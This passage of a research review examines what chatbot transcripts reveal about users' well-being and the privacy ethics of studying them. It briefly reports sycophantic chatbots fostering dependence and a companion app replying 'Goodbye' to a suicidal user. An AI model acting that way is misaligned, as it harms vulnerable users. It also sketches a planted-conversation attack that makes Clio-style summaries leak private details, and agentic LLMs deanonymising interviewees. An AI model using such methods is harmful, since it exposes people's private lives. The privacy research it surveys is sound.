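In the first analysis of the experiment, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjustment for how long they had used ChatGPT. This adjustment is risky because the assigned version may affect how long people chat, in which case comparing only people with equal usage can undo the benefit of random assignment. In its revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the separate paper on the experiment, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, even though the conversations differed between them.

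People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so all three explanations for the link remain possible. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which fits the idea that isolation leads to use. Heavier use also went with a larger fall in socialising (−0.22), but usage accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed.

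On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. In the French experiment, which had such a group, loneliness rose among chatbot users relative to that group.

### Character.AI users' chats and survey answers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States, 237 of whom donated chats. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their favourite one with words such as "friend" or "partner". An LLM found at least one companionship conversation in 92.9% of the donated histories.

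People may not notice or admit how attached they are, but the gap between 11.8% and 92.9% exaggerates this. The 11.8% comes from a survey question that allowed only one main reason, while the 92.9% includes any donor with at least one companionship conversation, out of about 20 on average. The 92.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that, among donors who had not named companionship as their main reason, 47.8% had such a conversation. Both figures could be right only if about 86% of donors had named it.

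In both the survey and the donated chats, the main result was that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. This held whether the researchers measured companionship use by people's stated main reason for using a chatbot, their description of the relationship or the share of companionship conversations in their donated chats. More intensive use in general went with higher well-being in the survey, but not in the analysis based on donated chats. That analysis had only 237 donors, who also chose what to share, so it may have been too weak to detect the link.

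All of this comes from one survey at one point in time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may seek out AI companions rather than become unhappy because of them.

### Following people up after advice

Researchers can learn what happened after a conversation by contacting the user again. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% took part again two to three weeks later.

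By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The transcripts looked safe, since only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice and a filter blocked those before participants read them. Without the filter, 22 people (about 1%) would have received at least one such message.

Many people followed the advice, but those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group right after the conversation, and there was no difference at the follow-up. An LLM judge's overall sycophancy score for a conversation didn't predict whether the user followed the advice.

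The control group, which had talked about hobbies, prevented two mistakes in judging the chatbot's advice. On standard questionnaires, about 6% to 8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. The rate was about the same in the control group, so it is not evidence that the advice did harm. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so the advice may not be the reason. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

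The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so Luettgau and colleagues can't say how people would have fared without a chatbot. Single short conversations with members of the general public are also weak evidence of how months of use would affect someone in crisis.

Several studies from 2026 help with parts of this problem:

- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Users of sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real social interactions. Most people given a choice preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood. Their transcripts would probably show happy users.
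- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and surveyed them after each conversation. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, not with how much it knew about the person. But everyone chatted for five days, so the study can't compare them with people who didn't chat.
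- Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let people discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. In the logs, the chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often, and participants found them more convincing. The donation decisions didn't differ between the groups. A reply can look very persuasive and change nothing, although people may be easier to sway about a marriage than about a donation.

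A chatbot's benefit also has to be judged against the alternatives, which its transcripts don't show. 404 Media describes an experiment in which 300 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% in each of the other groups. Students in both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages didn't reflect the difference in loneliness.

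### Judging a reply on what the chatbot knew

Transcripts can still help us judge safety despite all that they leave out, because people can often judge a decision without knowing how it turned out. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient who has just mentioned a penicillin allergy has made a mistake, even if the patient never takes it.

Some chatbot replies are wrong whatever the user does next, such as the companion app's "Goodbye" to a suicidal user. A user's later death also doesn't turn a careful reply into a bad one.

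This standard also works when the user's situation is unclear. Raters can't tell whether the man with the resignation letter was manic. But he had mentioned a week of almost no sleep, and many people who might write such a message would be at risk, so the chatbot should have asked about his sleep before drafting anything. Raters may still disagree about how likely mania is. They also need to know whether the chatbot had a memory or instructions that don't appear in the transcript.

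Transcripts can show how many replies were bad, but not how many people they harmed. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that their chest has felt tight for an hour, and it tells each of them to rest until tomorrow. Five are having a heart attack, and three of those five would otherwise have gone to hospital. All 100 replies were wrong, because the chatbot had no way to identify the five. Researchers can count the 100 bad replies from the transcripts, but they would need medical records to find the five heart attacks and a comparison group to estimate how many people the advice kept from going to hospital.

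## What do researchers owe the people whose conversations they read?

Medical records and follow-up interviews would fill some of the gaps in a transcript, but they would also expose more of the user's life. The transcripts already contain things that people may have told nobody else. Researchers who read them have duties to the users, to the people the users write about, and to whoever labels the text.

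### Does a click amount to consent?

Consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, agree to that particular use, and are free to refuse. WildChat does fairly well by this standard. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes an agreement that covered both collecting and sharing data, and people who refused lost only access to a free chatbot.

But people agreed before they knew what they would write. A visitor might agree in order to get help with an essay and be writing about her marriage an hour later. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of what people reveal in WildChat, adds that nobody can tell whether users thought they were addressing the chatbot, the company behind it, or the researchers who would publish the conversation.

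LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on terms of use, which are weaker evidence because so few people read them. They may permit a website to release a conversation, but they don't show that the user expected it to. European law is also stricter about health data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, research under legal safeguards, or the person having "manifestly" made the data public. A message about one's own depression is health data, so researchers who collect share links in Europe may have to argue that users manifestly made their conversations public by creating the links.

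An episode from the summer of 2025 is a good test of that argument. ChatGPT users creating a share link could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The notice that the conversation could then appear in web searches was in smaller, greyer text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*. Fortune (2025) reports that Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, at first called the label "sufficiently clear". After an outcry, OpenAI removed the option, and Stuckey said it had "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

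These users had ticked a box that mentioned web searches, and OpenAI still concluded that some of them hadn't meant to publish anything. Someone who only creates a share link has agreed to much less, and has not consented to research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* says the links are for sharing conversations with "friends, colleagues, and collaborators", and Engadget notes that people may also create them to find a conversation again later.

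A link that the user posted on a public forum comes closer, because the user clearly expected strangers to read the conversation. For about 63% of the conversations its maintainers scored for harm, *sharetrawl* records how they found the link, so researchers could restrict a study to links from public posts. They would still have to check who posted each link, since a friend may have posted a conversation that the user shared privately.

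### What automatic removal leaves behind

Even people who agree to publication usually expect to stay anonymous. Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages. To test how well this had worked, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a second, commercial detector on 5,000 English conversations from the first release. They took one conversation per hashed IP address and left out very short messages and ones with the same opening.

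This detector found some kind of personal detail in more than 70% of users' queries, but that figure isn't the share of users who could be identified. Most of the details were names of people and organisations, and many came from stories, where the software can't distinguish invented people from real ones. It also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses. The strings it labelled as bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access keys for software services, which are also private. It did correctly label one passport number. About half of the translation requests contained personal details, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and emails.

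The study's second finding matters more for sensitive conversations. A great deal of what people would want to hide contains no name or number at all, such as a user's drug habits or sexual preferences. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore drew up 11 sensitive topics and had GPT-4 label the same 5,000 conversations:

- education, quoted computer code, and job, visa and other applications
- finance and company business
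- health care, and emotions and mental health
- personal relationships, and sexual and erotic content
- hobbies and habits, devotion to particular books or shows, and politics and religion

Hobbies and habits came up in 8.7% of conversations, health care in 4.1%, and politics and religion in 0.7%. For each topic, the team read 20 conversations GPT-4 had labelled and found that, on average, 87% of the labels were correct. They dropped a twelfth topic, quoted emails and messages, because its accuracy was below 70%. They did not report how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 had missed, so the true shares could be higher.

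Before publishing, the team told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples it had found. The paper prints real messages with names and other identifying details changed. This protects users from casual readers, but anyone can download WildChat and search it for the words that were left unchanged. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* paraphrases all of its WildChat examples, which makes such a search much harder.

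### Details that identify someone only together

Suppose a user in a city of 200,000 mentions in one conversation that she is a midwife, in another that she has twins, and in a third that she moved there from Portugal in 2019. If one resident in 1,000 is a midwife, 200 people fit the first detail. If one in 50 has twins, about four fit the first two. If one in 100 came from Portugal that year, the expected number who fit all three by chance is 0.04, so anyone who fits is almost certainly her. Software that removes identifying details would not delete "midwife" or "twins".

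WildChat's hashed IP addresses make it easier to identify people, because an intruder can use them, as researchers do, to collect details that a person spread across separate conversations.

Identifying people from such details used to take skill and patience. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested how much language models with web search have changed this, using interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had conducted the interviews and published them with some details removed. In 24 of them, the scientist described published work. Li linked six of these to specific publications, including single-author theses, which identify the scientist outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six successful cases from the same interviews.

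Li's exchange with Anthropic shows how much what participants consent to can differ from what they expect. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But elsewhere in the same project, the interview script included a statement that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could reasonably have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

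In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews in the collection and found 43 matches (3.4%). They couldn't tell how many people a better attack would have found, because nobody had published the interviewees' identities, so they generated 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of these. After software masked the names in a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, roughly halving the models' average accuracy.

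These rates overstate the risk of identification for most chatbot users, because Wen and Li chose people who had web pages about themselves. A stranger would find it much harder to identify someone with little presence online. But for intimate conversations, the most dangerous reader may be an ex-partner, parent or employer who already knows about the twins and the move from Portugal, and so could identify the user without searching the web.

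### People who never agreed

When a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband is abusive, the transcript describes him too, perhaps including his job, drinking and medical history. He didn't accept the chatbot's terms of use or create a link to share the conversation. He can't ask for the conversation to be deleted if he doesn't know it exists, and he can't respond to what she says about him, which may be untrue.

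Researchers can't ask permission from everyone a user mentions, but they can limit what they expose about those people. They can replace names with roles such as "husband" or "manager", which still gives raters what they need to judge the advice. When they describe a case, they can also leave out details about other people and report accusations as the user's account rather than as fact. These steps don't fully prevent someone who knows the people involved from recognizing them.

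### Ordinary protections and their costs

Ethics committees are the usual safeguard in universities, but they may not look closely at public datasets. US federal rules exempt secondary research on identifiable private information from the usual requirements if the information is publicly available. That exemption suits old newspapers better than conversations whose authors didn't expect an audience. A committee could still ask what users were told and how the team will handle any names it finds, though this would delay the research somewhat.

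Gated access limits who can read the text. To use ShareTrawl, researchers must promise not to identify anyone, not to pass the data on, and to delete conversations that the maintainers later remove. The maintainers can't easily check whether researchers keep these promises once they have the files. Gating also makes it harder for other teams to repeat a study, and a company that controlled access could keep out its critics.

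Deletion on request helps only people who know they are in a dataset. To have a conversation removed from ShareTrawl, a user must start a discussion on the dataset's community page and give the address of the shared conversation. The maintainers then delete it from the current and earlier versions. But a public request could draw attention to the conversation the user wants to hide, so a private contact address would be better. Teams that publish labels can also release them with conversation ID numbers instead of text, so that deleted conversations don't remain in their release.

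Paraphrasing a transcript protects the person in it, but readers then have to trust the researcher's summary. This is a problem when a finding depends on wording, such as when raters disagree about whether a reply was dismissive.

Sometimes the best protection is not to publish the conversations. Participants in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) had agreed that the researchers could share their dialogues after anonymisation. The team tried to anonymise them but couldn't remove every identifying detail, such as the year of a promotion combined with the year of a move to industry. It released its chatbots, questionnaires and codebooks instead.

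### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies can also publish descriptions of groups of conversations rather than the conversations themselves. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information.
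2. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

The midwife's conversation might end up in a group about the strain of raising young children, with no mention of Portugal. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the system produces free text and relies on models following instructions.

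*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) shows how much the second and third layers matter, using a much simpler system. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the group descriptions quoted example messages, planted text leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped the leaks, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The deletion rules included patterns written to match the planted text, so the result is less reassuring for real users, who identify themselves in ways that nobody has written a rule for.

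Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations designed to make the system reveal more about that person. In tests on artificial medical conversations, the attack recovered the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it rated as high-confidence were almost always right. The model that checks descriptions for private information often missed the leak.

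Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. It hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to examine data from the pilot it ran with outside researchers in 2026, and in two weeks they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know enough about a study to try the attack. They also object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and they are right, since the Imperial team worked from finished group descriptions.

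But the 65% overstates the danger to any one person, because the target's conversation was always in the data. Anthropic draws a random sample for each study. Suppose it samples one conversation in 1,000 and requires 50 per group. An attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations for 49 of them to be sampled. The target's conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled, so the attack would succeed at most 0.065% of the time. The risk would be higher for someone with many conversations on the same subject, or in a study that used all the conversations about a rare illness.

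### A mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy offers protection that doesn't depend on a model's good behaviour. The idea is to add enough randomness that the published results would look much the same whether or not any one conversation was in the data. Formally, a method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation and any set of possible results E,

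Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, including someone's conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system like Clio with this guarantee. It groups conversations with some randomness, picks common keywords for each group from a fixed list, and has a language model write the description from the keywords alone. The team ran Urania and an ordinary version on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the ordinary version's topics Urania recovered. In the table, ε is the total over all the steps, including the choice of keywords.

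| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest change in the chance of a result (e^ε) | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | About 3,000 times | 27% |
| High | 5 | About 150 times | 8% |

Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak theoretical guarantee, and it loses most of the topics. Rare topics, including crises, are probably lost first. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, so someone who has written to a chatbot about her depression 50 times gets much less protection.

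Counts are much easier to protect than descriptions. Suppose 150 of 100,000 conversations mention suicidal plans, and a company wants to publish that count. With ε = 1, the standard method adds random noise that typically shifts the count by one or two. To protect all of a user's conversations together, when each user may have up to 20 such conversations, the noise must be 20 times as large, or about 28 conversations either way, which is still tolerable. A company could publish how common crises are with a strong privacy guarantee, even if it couldn't safely describe them.

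### The less anyone reads, the harder it is to check

Neither kind of privacy corrects a wrong label. If a model mistakes a novelist for someone in crisis, differential privacy protects the novelist's privacy, but the published results still include the mistake. Anthropic (2026) found in its pilot that such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its published accuracy figures for Clio cover only the topics of conversations. Anthropic warns that it has not validated the tool in the same way for judgments about how Claude behaved or how users felt, the judgments that studies of sensitive conversations need.

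People can check the labels without reading every conversation. In the Ash audit, clinicians and psychologists read at most 944 of the 20,000 conversations, with the users' consent, and this was enough to find many of the safety classifier's misses. A company could ask each user in a random sample to let a few named clinicians read one conversation in a secure system that prevents copying. People with the most painful conversations would probably refuse more often, making the checks weakest where they matter most, but this still seems much better than having no checks.

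### The people who label the text

Tamkin and colleagues say they built Clio partly to protect human reviewers, because the work is repetitive and some of the text is distressing. Better detectors can make each hour of review harder. When the Ash audit's team tightened its detector, the psychologists had far fewer conversations to read, but the share involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 16% to 51%.

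Teams should therefore plan for how much distressing text a person reads in a day, not just the total. They can mix in ordinary conversations, which are also needed to measure false alarms, and let raters skip subjects close to their own lives. Raters should know what they will see before they accept the job, and should be able to stop without losing pay for work already done. These rules matter most for online workers, who label alone and may have nobody to talk to afterwards. Students need them too, because they may find it hard to refuse a supervisor.

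With an LLM judge, people don't have to read most of the conversations, but someone still has to label examples to check the judge's accuracy.

### When someone in the data is at risk

A researcher who opens WildChat and finds a person planning suicide can do almost nothing for that person. The conversation is at least a year old, and the dataset gives only a region and a scrambled IP address. Trying to identify the person would be a serious intrusion and might reveal a past crisis to their family or employer. The researcher can tell the maintainers if the text contains a real name or address, and can avoid quoting it. Beyond that, researchers can mainly use what they learn to make chatbots respond better to others in similar situations.

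With donated histories, the team can usually reach the donor, so it has to decide in advance what it will do if a donor seems to be in danger. It should tell donors whether anybody will read their messages and how soon, because some might otherwise assume that a professional is watching over them. It can also give every donor details of crisis services at the start. If the team will contact donors who seem to be in danger, it needs a clinician to decide when to do so and a rule about how recent the messages must be.

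Companies can act during a conversation and trace it to an account. Anthropic's Clio hides individuals when it is used for research, but a small number of authorised staff can run it without the minimum group sizes and link the results to accounts to enforce the company's rules. So when a company doesn't reach out to users in danger, the reason is partly choice and not only technical limits.

Companies have good reasons to be careful with that power. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the LLM judge from the Ash study would be wrong about 17 of every 20 conversations it flagged. Showing all 20 users a crisis line does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a great deal. Mehta also warns that people may stop asking chatbots about suicide, abuse or addiction if they fear exposure. Companies should therefore respond within the conversation first, have a trained person review any case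 before contacting anyone else, and tell users beforehand that this can happen.

### Should public datasets of intimate conversations exist?

The case for public datasets is that companies otherwise control nearly all the evidence about their own products. Researchers can download WildChat without a company's approval, and others can check their results against the same text. Gupta and colleagues justify using it on the grounds that users explicitly consented and the public urgently needs to know how people use chatbots, but they admit that some risk remains. Even systems designed to keep conversations private depend on public ones. Urania and CLIOPATRA tested their methods on public conversations, as did the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot.

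The case against publishing conversations is that users bear nearly all of the risk of research that benefits the public, the risk grows over time, and publication can't be undone. Somebody who agreed to WildChat's terms in April 2023 could hardly have foreseen that three years later a stranger might spend 50 cents trying to identify them. Deleting a conversation from the official copy doesn't delete it from the copies people have already downloaded.

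Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial alternative. It lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. But it applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so researchers can use it to study a chatbot only if the chatbot falls under such a designation. They must also protect any personal data they receive.

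Open release still seems justified for most ordinary conversations whose users clearly agreed to it. For conversations about suicide, illness, abuse or sex, a university or public archive should hold the text and decide who may read it, so that the company doesn't control access and the text isn't open to everyone online. The organisers of future datasets could also ask for consent again at the end of a conversation, when people know what they have written. Many people would refuse to publish conversations about a crisis, so the dataset would underestimate how common crises are, but the people in it would have known what they were agreeing to share.
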